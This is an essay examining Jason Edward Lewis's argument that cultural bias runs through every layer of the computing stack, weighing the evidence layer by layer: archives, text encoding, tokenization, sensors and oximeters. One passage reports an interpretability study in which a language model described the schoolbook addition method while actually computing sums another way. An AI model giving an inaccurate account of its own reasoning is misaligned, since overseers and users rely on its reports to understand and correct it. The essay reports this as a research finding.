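# Jason Edward Lewis's "Troubling the Monocultural Stack": cultural bias in the layers of computing

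## What is the essay, and what is a computing stack?

"An Orderly Assemblage of Biases: Troubling the Monocultural Stack" is an essay by Jason Edward Lewis, a digital media theorist, poet and software designer. A computing stack is the ordered layers of hardware and software that make up a computer system, and Lewis argues that cultural assumptions enter at every layer. Dartmouth College Press published the essay in October 2019 as the last of thirteen chapters in *Afterlives of Indigenous Archives*, a collection edited by Ivy Schweitzer and Gordon Henry. Lewis later edited the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), in which a working group extended the idea of the stack to include the mining of a computer's materials and their return to the earth.

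### A chapter on computers in a book about archives

The collection grew out of a conference, "Indigenous Archives in the Digital Age", at Dartmouth College in September 2016. Its subtitle honours the Occom Circle, a digital edition of papers by and about Samson Occom, an eighteenth-century Mohegan minister and writer. The chapters deal mostly with the work of archivists, historians and language teachers. Topics include who should decide what an archive keeps, how to translate Cherokee manuscripts, and how to return old recordings of Anishinaabemowin to a community where nobody speaks the language at home any longer.

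Many of the contributors put some hope in digital tools. Kovalyova, in *Review of Seeking a New Life for Indigenous Archives*, highlights the opening chapter, where Timothy Powell presents digital archives as a way to overcome the limits of paper ones, because they can include songs, dance and regalia as well as documents. Others are warier. Susan Paterson Glover, writing on Cree texts, grants that digitisation widens readership but expects communities to lose control over who sees the material. Damián Baca, in the chapter just before Lewis's, wants designers to use the graphical screen for non-alphabetic writing.

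All of these plans depend on software, and a digital archive can hold only what its software accepts as data. In her chapter of Schweitzer and Henry's collection, Jennifer O'Neal, an archivist and a member of the Confederated Tribes of Grand Ronde, advises archives to attach access rules to recordings of stories that are meant to be told only at certain times of the year, or only by women or only by men. If the catalogue program has one access field with two settings, open and closed, an archivist can't enter "winter only" there. She can type it into a notes field, where a careful visitor may read it, but the program will still play the recording in July.

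Programmers can write software with room for such rules. Powell describes Mukurtu, a system designed by Kimberly Christen and her team, which runs a shared archive of the Plateau peoples of the American Northwest. Visitors enter the archive through a tribe rather than through the names of the collectors, who were mostly non-Native. The limit is therefore a decision that somebody made, usually earlier and with other users in mind, and Lewis's chapter is about such decisions. In a passage that Kovalyova quotes, Lewis writes that present systems admit "only certain kinds of information as data", and that the operations they can perform are an "impoverished" selection from what people do every day. A catalogue can store a recording, copy it and match it to a query, but it doesn't take account of who is in the room, as a storyteller does.

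Lewis came to the subject through his work in the computer industry. He is Hawaiian and Samoan, and has degrees in symbolic systems (a mixture of computing, philosophy and cognitive science) from Stanford and in design from the Royal College of Art in London. He worked in Silicon Valley research laboratories, including Interval Research, and is now professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montréal. In a June 2021 interview for Digital Earth's *Break the Digital Monoculture*, Lewis recalled loving programming, which he saw as a writing practice like poetry, and slowly noticing that he was "one of the only brown bodies in most of these rooms". He and the Mohawk artist Skawennati founded Aboriginal Territories in Cyberspace, which trains Indigenous people to make games, animation and other digital work.

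### From the search box to the processor

Each layer of a stack relies on the one below it. People who use computers see only the top layer, and most programmers work on one or two. The easiest way to see the rest is to follow a single action down through the stack.

Schweitzer and Henry's collection includes a real example. Powell describes a researcher searching an archive's website for documents about King Philip, the Wampanoag leader who went to war with the New England colonists in 1675. The researcher enters "King Philip" and gets "No entries found." Entering "Metacom", his Indigenous name, brings up two letters, one from Wait Winthrop to John Winthrop, Jr., and one from Roger Williams.

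The interface is the part of the system that the researcher sees and touches, here a blank search box, a button and a list of results. It does not show her that the archive consists of records with separate fields for author, title, subject and so on, or that the box may search only some of those fields. Powell remarks that finding an ancestor through such a box takes a good deal of knowledge of Western archival systems, since the ancestor will seldom be listed as an "author".

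The application, which is the catalogue program itself, sits below the interface. It searches its data, the records that archivists have typed in over the years, for the same eleven characters. The archivists filled in those records according to standards, such as the Library of Congress's list of approved subject headings or Dublin Core, a short set of fields for describing any object. For example, the University of Pennsylvania library's record for Schweitzer and Henry's book lists Gordon Henry as "Henry, Gordon, 1955-", on the assumption that a name has a family part to file it under and that a year of birth will separate him from other Gordon Henrys. The book has the word "Indigenous" in its title, but the record puts it under the heading "Indians of North America".

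When a man has two names, cataloguers can enter a cross-reference that sends anyone who looks up one name to the other. If nobody has entered one, the application compares "King Philip" with "Metacom" and finds no match.

The application is a text that programmers wrote in a programming language such as Java or Python. The language has a small fixed vocabulary and a strict grammar, and another program translates it into instructions the machine can carry out. It also provides ready-made types of data, including whole numbers, true-or-false values, lists, and "strings", which are sequences of characters. A name is normally stored as a string. Two strings are equal if and only if they contain the same characters in the same order. A programmer who wants the program to handle "the same man, under the name the English used" must write code to do so. The language does handle many tedious details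 for her, such as where the characters are stored in the machine's memory.

The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, handles that, along with much else. It divides the machine's time and memory among the running programs, passes keystrokes to the right one and fetches files. When the application needs the archive's records, it sends the operating system a request with the name of a file. The operating system finds the pieces of that file, which may be scattered across a disk, and delivers them as a single file, so the catalogue's programmer doesn't need to know what sort of disk it is.

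The processor, the chip that carries out a program's instructions, is at the bottom of this short version of the stack. It can carry out only a limited set of very simple instructions, such as copying a number from memory, adding two numbers, comparing two numbers, or jumping to another instruction depending on the result, but it carries out billions of them a second. By this stage the letters are numbers too. In the standard code, a capital K is 75 and a capital M is 77. To compare "King Philip" with "Metacom", the processor loads 75 and 77, finds that they differ, and jumps ahead to the next record. The result then passes back up the stack. The failed comparison becomes a "false" in the program, the "false" leaves the list of results empty, and the interface shows the empty list as three words on a screen.

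A working catalogue is more complicated than this. It runs on at least two computers, the researcher's and the archive's, each with a full stack, and they communicate through agreed standards called computing protocols. The program probably ignores capital letters and searches a prepared index instead of reading every record. The outcome is the same, because the fact that King Philip was Metacom is knowledge about people, and no lower layer can supply it unless someone has put it into the data.

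### Why the lower layers are hard to change

Engineers deliberately hide each layer's workings, because nobody could build a catalogue if they had to think about disks and electrical signals at every step. As a result, the layers above come to depend on the ones below behaving exactly as they always have, and the lower a layer is, the more is built on it.

Changes near the top of the stack take fairly little work. The California Language Archive, another of Powell's examples, shows visitors a map instead of the blank box. Clicking on a point brings up everything the archive has in the language of that place, and the speakers who took part are credited next to the researchers. A web designer can make that change without touching the operating system. Changing the data takes more work. The American Philosophical Society in Philadelphia, where Powell worked, added to its guide the names of more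 than a hundred Indigenous contributors whom its older catalogue had left out. This was part of a digitisation and partnership programme that drew more than three million dollars in grants.

Computers store capital M as the number 77. Nobody proposes changing that number, because nearly every existing file, program and web page would garble its Ms until someone converted it. Unicode, the code that most computers now use for text, has room for over a million characters, but its designers kept an American code from the 1960s, unaltered, as the first 128. Similarly, the chips in most Windows computers still carry out instructions that Intel defined for a processor it sold in 1978, although almost everything else about the chips has changed.

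The lower layers change all the time. Manufacturers replace the physical parts every year or two, and old software keeps running on the faster chips. The agreements between layers last longer: the list of instructions, the table of numbers for letters, the form in which a program requests a file. A company can change even these if it controls enough of the stack and is willing to pay. When Apple moved its Macintosh computers from Intel's processors to its own in 2020, it supplied a translating program so that its customers' existing software would still work. A tribal archive with a grant and two programmers can't do this, so it has to work with the lower layers as they are.

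### Other stacks, and three terms

Lewis uses "stack" in this engineers' sense. In a keynote to internet researchers in Montréal, according to notes on the blog snurb.info (2018), he compared the way white supremacy runs through the structures of society to the hardware and software stack under a digital interface, whose rules bind the user and leave no real way out. Two other writers use the word differently. In *The Black Stack* (2014), the design theorist Benjamin Bratton describes a single world-spanning Stack of six layers (Earth, Cloud, City, Address, Interface and User) as a model of political geography, meant to explain how computing on that scale unsettles the authority of states over territory. *Toward a Diversity Stack* (Liu, 2020) proposes a stack for scholars in the digital humanities that would combine methods for handling many languages and unrepresentative collections of texts,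 at the lower levels, with theories of identity at the top.

A bias, here, is a built-in tendency to favour some people, purposes or kinds of information over others, whether or not anyone intended it. The search for King Philip is a fair example, because the system favoured people who already knew how its records worked. It is also a slightly awkward one, because the catalogue included the Wampanoag leader's own name but not the colonists' name for him, so this was not a simple case of leaving Indigenous people out.

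Monoculture in farming means growing one crop across a whole field. Applied to computing, it means that one cultural tradition supplies the assumptions for an entire system. Lewis told Digital Earth that he had read a definition of intelligence in an artificial intelligence journal, followed by twenty responses, and found that every response took intelligence to mean, in his abbreviation, "rational self-serving goal seeking". His summary is hostile, but it shows what he means by monoculture, since twenty experts can disagree at length without any of them questioning the premise they share.

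Both words depend on a third, epistemology, which is an account of what counts as knowledge and how people gain it. Lewis (2021) argues in *From Impoverished Intelligence to Abundant Intelligences* that the artificial intelligence industry has an epistemology problem, not an ethics problem, and that its recurring trouble with bias is a symptom. Powell makes a similar point about archives, whose search systems rely on subject headings and named authors. The communities whose papers they hold may instead remember their history by clan, by genealogy, or through the stories and songs that belong to particular ceremonies.

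Powell also describes a 2010 meeting at the American Philosophical Society where the Ojibwe elder Larry Aitken had a large pictographic map of the Ojibwe migration story spread across the table. The society held the map among the papers of the anthropologist A. Irving Hallowell. Aitken told the administrators that the story was not theirs, and that his people still had the birchbark scrolls in their lodges from which someone had copied the map. He said the Ojibwe had always kept archives: "It's just an archive with a different symbol."

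## How does the essay argue that bias runs through every layer?

Lewis's argument starts with what a computer can't take in and ends with a disaster. The steps below follow the outline in Kovalyova's review, which quotes pages 219 and 227 of the book and paraphrases page 220.

1. Computer systems admit only some kinds of information as data, and they recognise only an "impoverished" part of what people do in daily life.
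2. As digital inventions multiply, old biases often stay lodged in the newer and more complex systems.
3. People do not understand the machines they have made.
4. People and machines may therefore become incomprehensible to each other, and disaster would follow.

The essay's case that bias runs through every layer combines two arguments. The first is that computers have room for only part of human life, and each generation of systems passes that limit on to the next. The second is that nobody can follow what the machines are doing. Lewis joins them on page 227, where he writes that people are "only now waking up to the corruptions permeating all levels of the stack". As evidence, he says there that people struggle to say what complex computational processes consist of (their "ontology") and can't foresee what happens when those processes interact with one another or with the human and natural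 world, though neither difficulty is obviously about culture.

The title's phrase "an orderly assemblage" relates to the argument about narrowness. It is most naturally read as a description of the stack, where every layer takes the one below it as given. This makes the biases harder to remove than separate prejudices, which engineers could remove one at a time. For example, a museum that builds a phone app on top of its old catalogue inherits the catalogue's fields, whatever the app's designers think of them.

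Old assumptions can also get into a new system through its data. Suppose a library trains a program on its existing records to suggest subject headings for new books. If those records put books about Indigenous peoples under "Indians of North America", the program will suggest that heading for the next one. Nobody has to write this rule, so it won't appear in the code.

### A feature and not a bug

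Lewis had made much of this argument a year before the book came out, in his October 2018 keynote to the Association of Internet Researchers. According to notes by the media scholar Bruns (2018), in *Towards Indigenous Understandings of Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis called white bias a feature of society and not a bug. He argued that biases produce more biases because people build new data and systems on old ones, resulting in a millennia-long "epistemological inertia". The phrase suggests that an account of knowledge stays in use because so much already depends on it, even if nobody defends it any more.

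Lewis's main example was machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. It continues the patterns in existing data, often by methods that companies keep secret. Lewis cited the researcher Kate Crawford's view that machine learning is the encoding of bias, contrary to the industry's promise that it would be free of bias.

The word "feature" could suggest that somebody planned the bias. In The Good Robot's *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI* (2022), the podcast's hosts asked Lewis to explain a similar line of his, which traced bias to knowledge systems "designed over centuries to benefit white men first and foremost". He replied that in North America one can fairly well predict which side of town the non-white residents live on. People in any one town have a local story about it, but the same pattern turns up across the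 country, and legislation, custom, migration and conflict all lie behind it. The example shows well how many causes can produce a regular result. It gives less support to the word "designed", since lawmakers intended some of those causes but nobody intended the whole pattern.

In a 2021 interview with Digital Earth, Lewis makes a more exact claim, that the statistical approach at the core of machine learning harms smaller populations "almost by definition". He is mostly right, because training normally reduces the average error over all the examples. If 99 per cent of the examples come from a large population and 1 per cent from a small one, a change that cuts the large population's error rate by 0.1 percentage points lowers the average by 0.099 points. If the same change raises the small population's error rate by 9 points, that adds only 0.09 points to the average. The average error still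 falls, so training keeps the change.

However, when two populations need the same thing from a model, data from one helps the other. Engineers can also give the small population's errors more weight, if they know that population exists and think to check. The effect doesn't depend on who built the system. If Hawaiian engineers trained a speech model mostly on Hawaiian, it would probably serve Samoan speakers badly for the same reason. Culture influences the system earlier, when somebody decides to treat everyone as one population and judge the model by its average performance. Lewis told The Good Robot that people have "benefited mightily" from technology designed for millions of users, but that designers have overwritten much that matters locally by assuming a universal user.

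### What Lewis would do about it

Kovalyova says little about a remedy. She says the chapter turns to "the idea of crafting innovations" in computing, and she concludes that archivists should think about the social consequences of their work as well as about manuals and cheap workflows. Her conclusion describes an attitude more than a plan, and she likewise finds the collection as a whole short of concrete steps.

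Lewis was more specific in the keynote, where he took his model from the novel *Riding the Trail of Tears*. In it, virtual reality recreates the forced removal of the Cherokee from their lands, and those inside the system develop it beyond what its designers intended. He then described projects at the Initiative for Indigenous Futures, which he directs. Its members were translating the programming languages C++ and C# into Hawaiian, writing fiction about Indigenous cultures and artificial intelligence, and asking how Indigenous distinctions between animate and inanimate things might apply to intelligent machines. He warned outsiders against simply appropriating these ideas, and said that there is no single Indigenous perspective, even within one culture.

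By June 2021, as Lewis told Digital Earth, his main research question was how to work with interested communities to capture an Indigenous epistemology and formalise it so that a computer could work with it "in a way that doesn't do violence to those epistemologies". This is difficult because formalising a body of knowledge means deciding which parts of it a machine will store, so the new system will also admit only some kinds of information as data. But the community would make that choice, and could keep some things out entirely.

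Lewis wants Indigenous people to keep using computers. In the 2022 podcast, he said that they had survived by adapting to new technologies and by developing their own. His aims were to adapt existing tools now and, over the longer term, to build enough skill within communities to make systems "from the ground up".

### Does a design's origin make it harmful?

Even if Lewis is right about where computing comes from, it doesn't follow that computing harms anybody. The numerals 0 to 9 come from India and reached Europe through mathematicians writing in Arabic, and an English accountant is no worse off for using them. A processor that adds two numbers gives a Mohawk archive and a university library the same correct answer.

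Every way of recording leaves things out, so pointing out that computers do doesn't help the argument either. A musical score, for example, omits most of what an audience hears. If omission alone made a design harmfully biased, every design would be, and the charge would not count against any particular one.

Lewis's best reply is to judge a system by its consequences. In the conversation with The Good Robot, he objected that engineers define bias as a mathematical fault, a skew in a sample that they can correct. A system can be free of that fault and still be "horribly" biased in its consequences. His example was the network of surveillance cameras in British towns. The cameras and facial recognition software may work exactly as specified, but somebody higher up decided that it was acceptable to watch a whole town. He said engineers who consider only the mathematics are looking at "the wrong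 level of the problem".

This answers the objection about origin, because it makes harm depend on what happens to the people under the cameras. But it is hard to reconcile with the essay's wider claim. Lewis said that the bias in this case was not necessarily in the cameras or the software, and he placed it in "the systems above". If so, a layer can be sound while people use it unjustly. An unjust result is then not enough to show that every level of the stack is corrupt, and somebody has to examine the levels to find out.

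A more useful test of bias than origin is whether designers from another tradition would plausibly have chosen differently, and whether the difference disadvantages someone who can't easily avoid the system. Both are true of a catalogue program with no setting for "winter only" recordings, but not of the processor's addition instruction. This test supports much of Lewis's argument while allowing some parts of the stack to be unbiased.

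According to Bruns's record of the keynote, Lewis also asked what "new and different biases" Indigenous designs might introduce into the layers that others then build on. The ideas in such a system would have origins too, and Lewis wanted those origins to be more transparent than they are now. He therefore can't have thought that changing where the ideas come from would remove bias. His objection is better understood as one to monoculture, under which people may not realise that anyone made a choice.

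### Would the machines be opaque anyway?

Lewis's claim that people don't understand their machines has held up well, but its connection to culture is less clear. If programmers from every nation, all with an equal say, trained a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, they would end up with billions of weights. These are numbers that the training process adjusts little by little to reduce the model's errors. The programmers would know exactly how they had trained the model, but they still couldn't tell from looking at any particular weight what it was for.

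In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified copy of its inner workings from parts that respond to recognisable things, then traced how those parts influenced one another as it answered. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method schools teach, adding the units and carrying the one. The researchers checked their explanations by altering the parts and watching how the answers changed. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations covered only part of what the model did.

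Lewis's sentence "we do not actually understand them" is therefore now too absolute, though still closer to the truth than its opposite. The sum also strengthens the objection, because the model's method was opaque even though there is no cultural disagreement about 36 plus 59. The model had learned to describe the schoolbook method when explaining addition, but it used a different method to add.

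Software that people write line by line can be just as surprising when programs react to each other. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs responded to one another's orders. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. Lewis describes this kind of interaction on page 227, but complexity seems to explain it without reference to culture.

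Lewis himself gave much the same explanation in the 2022 podcast. He said machine learning is good at finding patterns at scales too small or too large for people to grasp, which is a limit on human beings in general.

Lewis's answer is that culture helps decide what people build. In the same interview he complained that machine learning had "sort of eaten" the field of artificial intelligence and pushed aside earlier discussion of different kinds of intelligence. On this view, a narrow idea of intelligence led engineers and funders to prefer programs that score well over programs that people can understand. This suspicion is reasonable, but it is only part of the explanation. Lewis dates the rise of machine learning to the arrival of equipment that made it feasible, and builders with quite different values might also have chosen the method that had started to work.

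I think his stronger answer concerns how people live with something they don't understand.

A knowledge keeper once told Lewis that machine learning was not so different from having a vision, since both let people apprehend patterns they can't see in everyday life. The knowledge keeper found it exciting to gain another view of reality. Lewis told Digital Earth that the dominant culture is incompetent at dealing with non-human creatures because its main religious text puts man at the height and centre of creation. Indigenous protocols, he said, instead show how to begin and maintain a relationship with them. If so, cultural narrowness would explain why a society copes badly with opaque machines, though not why the machines are opaque.

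The same answer weakens the essay's last step. In Kovalyova's paraphrase, a lack of understanding "may" produce mutual incomprehensibility, which "will" lead to "inevitable disaster", and the move from "may" to "inevitable" needs an argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. This was fairly safe because they could see its effects on their patients and stop giving it. A town that uses an opaque program to decide who gets housing benefit also needs people who can tell when a decision is wrong, and the residents the program serves worst are likely to notice before its engineers do.

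## Which layers carry cultural assumptions when they are examined?

Lewis writes of corruptions at "all levels of the stack". *Relation-Oriented AI* (Brown, Whaanga and Lewis, 2023) repeats a broader principle from the position paper, that "all technical systems are cultural and social systems". A claim about all levels can only be checked one level at a time. At each layer it helps to ask whether the designers had a real alternative, whether their choice traces to a particular culture, and whether it disadvantages anyone. The cases below come from other researchers and engineers, not from Lewis's essay.

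### Hardware

In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. Every general-purpose computer can do the same, given enough memory and time, so an Intel processor and one from another tradition could compute exactly the same functions even if their instructions were quite different. This is a serious objection to looking for cultural assumptions in a chip.

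However, equivalent processors can differ in speed. A processor without a multiplication instruction can multiply by repeated addition, but it takes longer, and people seldom use a method that takes a thousand times longer. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the result a "hardware lottery", in which some research ideas succeed because they suit the chips that people already own. Equivalent systems can also differ in their defaults, which are what a system does when nobody changes the settings. And equivalence applies only after someone has turned the world into numbers, so no processor can recover a "winter only" rule that the catalogue never recorded.

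Defaults and data mostly belong to higher layers, so on this reply, bias in the hardware itself would mainly show up as a disadvantage to some group of people. Designers did have alternatives to two-valued digits. In 1958, engineers at Moscow State University built Setun, a computer that used three-valued digits. The media scholar Tara McPherson points out in *Why Are the Digital Humanities So White?* (2012) that other forms of computing were still viable until the 1960s, including analog machines, which calculate with continuous quantities like voltages. But two-valued switches won largely because they were cheap and reliable, and it is hard to name a people they disadvantaged.

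The byte, the smallest block of memory that most processors can address, is a better candidate. IBM chose eight bits for its System/360 computers in 1964, when many machines used six-bit characters. Fred Brooks, who managed the project, said the larger byte made room for lower-case letters. Most of the world's scripts have no lower case, so a particular writing system influenced the hardware. But eight bits also suit other scripts better than six, so the choice did no obvious harm.

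The media scholar Anna Everett wrote in 2002 about a computer that listed a "master" disk and a "slave" disk whenever it started. Manufacturers could replace those words without changing the circuits, so the words are weak evidence of cultural bias in the circuits. Overall, there is little evidence of cultural bias in hardware.

### Operating systems

McPherson's essay on UNIX is the best-known attempt to find race in an operating system. Ken Thompson began UNIX at Bell Labs in 1969, after the lab left MULTICS, a large system that the US Defense Department was funding. Linux and macOS descend from UNIX.

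UNIX is modular. It consists of small programs that each do one job and hide their workings from the rest, so a programmer can replace one without disturbing the others. A feature called the pipe sends the output of one program straight into another, so a program that sorts lines of text doesn't need information about where the lines came from.

McPherson compares the development of modular software with changes in American racism over the same period. She says racism moved from open forms, such as "Whites Only" signs, to covert ones. Detroit was more segregated by the 1980s than in earlier decades, although public language had become colour-blind. She likens both developments to a lenticular postcard, whose ridged surface holds two pictures but makes it nearly impossible to see both at once. In her view, modular software and covert racism both separate things from their context, and they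 may reinforce each other. She thinks universities do the same when they study code and race in different departments.

McPherson doesn't settle whether this is a cause or a parallel. She says she is "not so much arguing that one mode is causally related to the other", and that the programmers, many of them left-leaning hippies, weren't consciously encoding racism. But she also calls it "at best naive" to think that cultural and computational systems don't "mutually infect one another", which implies causation.

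Historians of computing argued about McPherson's essay on a mailing list in August 2015. Janet Abbate complained that McPherson keeps insisting on a connection and then admits she has no evidence for a direct one. Thomas Haigh listed more ordinary explanations for the modular design: the memory addressing of the machine Thompson used, the need to move UNIX between machines, a small team with little management, and the trouble MULTICS had run into with a different approach. He also pointed out that a critic could have read a highly centralised UNIX as the domination of white elites, which means this kind of reading doesn't explain why Bell Labs chose a modular design.

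Matthew Kirschenbaum defended the essay on the list. He took its core thesis to be that culture and computing influence each other, and asked who would seriously disagree. Probably few people would, but the thesis is too general to show that race influenced this particular system.

McPherson has described a parallel but has not shown that UNIX harms anyone. Haigh compared her essay with Langdon Winner's account of the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which reportedly kept out buses and so kept many poor and Black New Yorkers from a public beach. Whether or not that story is accurate, a low bridge can exclude people. UNIX pipes work the same way for everybody, and Haigh concluded that the technology is "shaped by culture, but it does not have politics". He suggested that McPherson could have argued instead that UNIX is hard to use and so favours people with an elite education or knowledgeable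 friends. That would be a real disadvantage, but someone would have to measure it.

UNIX does contain an assumption that is easier to trace. Its commands abbreviate English words, as most programming languages do, though a few programmers have since built languages on Cree or Hawaiian. Its programs also pass each other plain text, which for a long time meant text in ASCII, the American Standard Code for Information Interchange. Increment's *Unplain text* describes how ASCII became the foundation of early internet protocols, until people treated it as the same thing as digital text.

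### Text encoding

ASCII dates from 1963. It gives each character seven bits, which allows 2⁷ = 128 different numbers. Control signals take 33 of them, and the rest cover the space, the upper- and lowercase English letters, the digits and some punctuation.

The Hawaiian word for language, *ʻōlelo*, has six characters. ASCII includes the last four but not the ō or the opening ʻokina, a consonant pronounced as a catch in the throat. A typist restricted to ASCII has to write "olelo", perhaps with an apostrophe in front. The missing marks distinguish words. *Pau* means finished, *paʻu* soot, *paʻū* damp and *pāʻū* a skirt, but without the marks all four are written "pau".

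Unicode first appeared in 1991. UTF-8, which Thompson designed with Rob Pike in 1992, is the usual way to store Unicode's character numbers as bytes. It uses one byte for each of the 128 ASCII characters, two for the next 1,920 (including accented Latin letters, Greek, Hebrew and Arabic), and three or four for everything else. The table compares it with UTF-16, another way to store Unicode, which uses two bytes for every character shown.

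| Word | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 | Bytes in UTF-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| language | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| ʻōlelo | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| nēhiyawēwin (the Cree language, in Latin letters) | 11 | 13 | 22 |
| ᓀᐦᐃᔭᐍᐏᐣ (the same word in Cree syllabics) | 7 | 21 | 14 |

The designers could have chosen an encoding that treated English letters and Cree syllabics alike. They chose UTF-8 largely because existing ASCII files and programs would keep working, so the script that ASCII already supported takes up the least space. The extra space alone is a minor problem for Cree writers, since a million words of 21 bytes each take up 21 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs.

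Unicode added Canadian syllabics in 1999, 36 years after ASCII appeared, and it took until 2021 to add characters that Nattilik speakers in Nunavut needed. Each addition required a formal proposal, and then people had to make fonts and keyboards before anybody could type the new characters.

Software can be slow to handle right-to-left scripts properly, even when the characters are available. In *Right-to-Left (RTL) Text*, Ghorbaninejad, Gibson and Wrisley (2023) estimate that more than half a billion people have a first language written mainly from right to left, such as Arabic, Persian, Urdu or Hebrew. At one time, people typing Hebrew had to enter each line backwards. Unicode introduced controls for mixing directions in 1991 and added more in 2013. Five years later, according to *RTL and BiDi text handling in general*, a guide for developers of terminal programs, Firefox supported the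 newer controls on the Ubuntu operating system but the Chromium browser apparently did not.

Ghorbaninejad and colleagues conclude that the standards now largely exist and that the main problem is software that does not follow them. In January 2023 they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for "RTL" (right-to-left) and found more than 200,000 reported issues, over 38,000 of them unresolved. For example, matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, printed Arabic letters unjoined and in the wrong order. About 668,000 other code repositories depended on matplotlib, so their developers could inherit the fault without having considered Arabic at all.

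This is good evidence for Lewis's view that new systems inherit old assumptions. "Western" isn't quite the right name for the assumption that text runs from left to right, though, because Hindi, Thai and Cree syllabics do too.

### Data and models

Bytes also matter in language models, which process text as tokens, either whole words or fragments. Developers usually choose the tokens by a method called byte-pair encoding. A program starts with the 256 possible bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and makes that pair a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while characters in a rare script may remain split into separate bytes.

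*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) documents an extreme case, the vocabulary of Sarvam-M, which has about 131,000 tokens but none for the script of Odia, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers. Each Odia character therefore takes three tokens, one for each of its bytes in UTF-8. The Indian company Sarvam built Sarvam-M from a model by the French company Mistral and used that model's vocabulary. If a vocabulary similarly had no tokens for Cree syllabics, the seven in the table would take 21 tokens.

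Several studies have measured the effect across languages. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) divides the number of tokens in a translated text by the number in the English original. For Yoruba on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the ratio was 2.37. At that ratio, a Yoruba text that fills a 128,000-token context window would take only about 54,000 tokens in English. The extra cost is small for one person. At the study's price of $2.50 per million tokens, a thousand requests that each take 100 tokens in English would cost about 34 cents more in Yoruba.

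Yoruba uses Latin letters, so the script isn't the whole explanation. Indigenous languages also differ in how many characters each token covers. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025) found 0.41 characters per token for Ol Chiki, the script of the Santal people of India, and 2.64 for Austronesian languages, the family that includes Hawaiian and Samoan.

Lower accuracy is probably a bigger problem than price. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models' accuracy on five subjects with the number of tokens per word. According to the summary in *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026), more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy across 16 African languages. Speakers of languages that split into many tokens therefore tend to get worse answers, but this doesn't prove that the tokens caused the errors, because these languages also tend to have little text for a model to learn from.

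*FormosanBench* (2025) tested models on translation, speech recognition and summarising in three Indigenous languages of Taiwan. The models did poorly on all three tasks, and their translations and summaries were often unrelated to the original. Extra training substantially reduced speech recognition errors but barely improved translation, and most models got worse at summarising. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) asked three models about the grammar and other features of a hundred languages. Kutenai, from western North America, and Wichí, from Argentina and Bolivia, were among the languages with the lowest scores. Newer models may well do better.

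Language models don't always perform best in English. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three models on a comprehension task in 12 languages and found that they did better in several Romance languages than in English, including some with less training text. But the 12 languages came from five families of Europe, Asia and North Africa, so the result is little evidence of how well models comprehend Kutenai.

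There is less evidence about whose values the models reproduce. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) tested five open-weight models, which did well on several safety tasks but scored lower on knowledge of Indian culture and on social biases specific to India. A model can know little about one culture without promoting the values of another, so the lower scores on cultural knowledge don't establish whose values these models reproduce.

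Developers can fix some of this. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* offers a vocabulary that handles Indian scripts much better and splits English exactly as an existing OpenAI vocabulary does, so English speakers lose nothing. But as *The African Language Tax* (2026) points out, developers set the number of tokens per word when they train a model, and users can't reduce it without changing the model.

### Interfaces and sensors

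Translating an interface may not help if the layer beneath stays the same. Najla Jarkas and David Wrisley translated the labels of Voyant Tools, a program for analysing texts, into Arabic. Arabic attaches "the" and some prepositions to the following word, and the program's English-based language processing couldn't separate them. In one display, the Arabic words drifted out of the bubbles meant to contain them.

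Sensors can fail people more directly. Liao and Huebner's *Oppressive Things* discusses a 2015 video by T. J. Fitzpatrick in which a hotel's automatic soap dispenser responds to his friend's light skin but not to his own dark skin. Such dispensers shine infrared light and release soap when a hand reflects enough of it. Darker skin reflects less, so a threshold that works for light skin can fail for dark skin. Automatic taps often work the same way. The manufacturer could have used a stronger light or a lower threshold, and testing the dispenser on more people would probably have revealed the problem. The video doesn't show how common the fault is.

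The history is clearer for photographic film. For many years, laboratories adjusted their colours to match Kodak's "Shirley card", a picture of a light-skinned woman, and darker skin often printed badly. Kodak could have made film that was sensitive to a wider range of skin tones, although television engineers told the historian Lorna Roth that colour balance was purely a matter of physics. From the 1960s, the company researched regional tastes and sold different films in different markets. Liao and Huebner attribute the bias to the customers Kodak had in mind.

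The best measurements of harm come from medicine. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared its readings with blood tests. When the oximeter showed an apparently safe 92 to 96 per cent, the true level was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of Black patients and 3.6 per cent of white patients.

### Ranking the layers

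The table ranks the layers by the strength of the evidence, starting with the strongest.

| Layer | Real alternative? | Traces to a culture? | Disadvantages anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoding | Yes | Yes, an American standard | Yes, though Unicode has repaired much of it |
| Data and models | Yes | Yes, mainly through the training text | Yes, in cost and accuracy |
| Interfaces and sensors | Yes | Yes for film, less clear for dispensers | Yes, with the best measurements for oximeters |
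| Operating systems | Yes | A parallel, not a demonstrated cause | Not shown |
| Hardware | Yes | In places, such as the eight-bit byte | Not shown |

Text encoding comes first because a single standard, ASCII, meets all three conditions. Language models come second because, although their harm is better measured and more current, the effect of the designers' choices is harder to separate from the effect of a shortage of text. Sensors come third because the evidence is spread over different devices. The history comes from film, and the best measurements come from oximeters.

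## What does the guideline on the extended stack ask for, and can it be followed?

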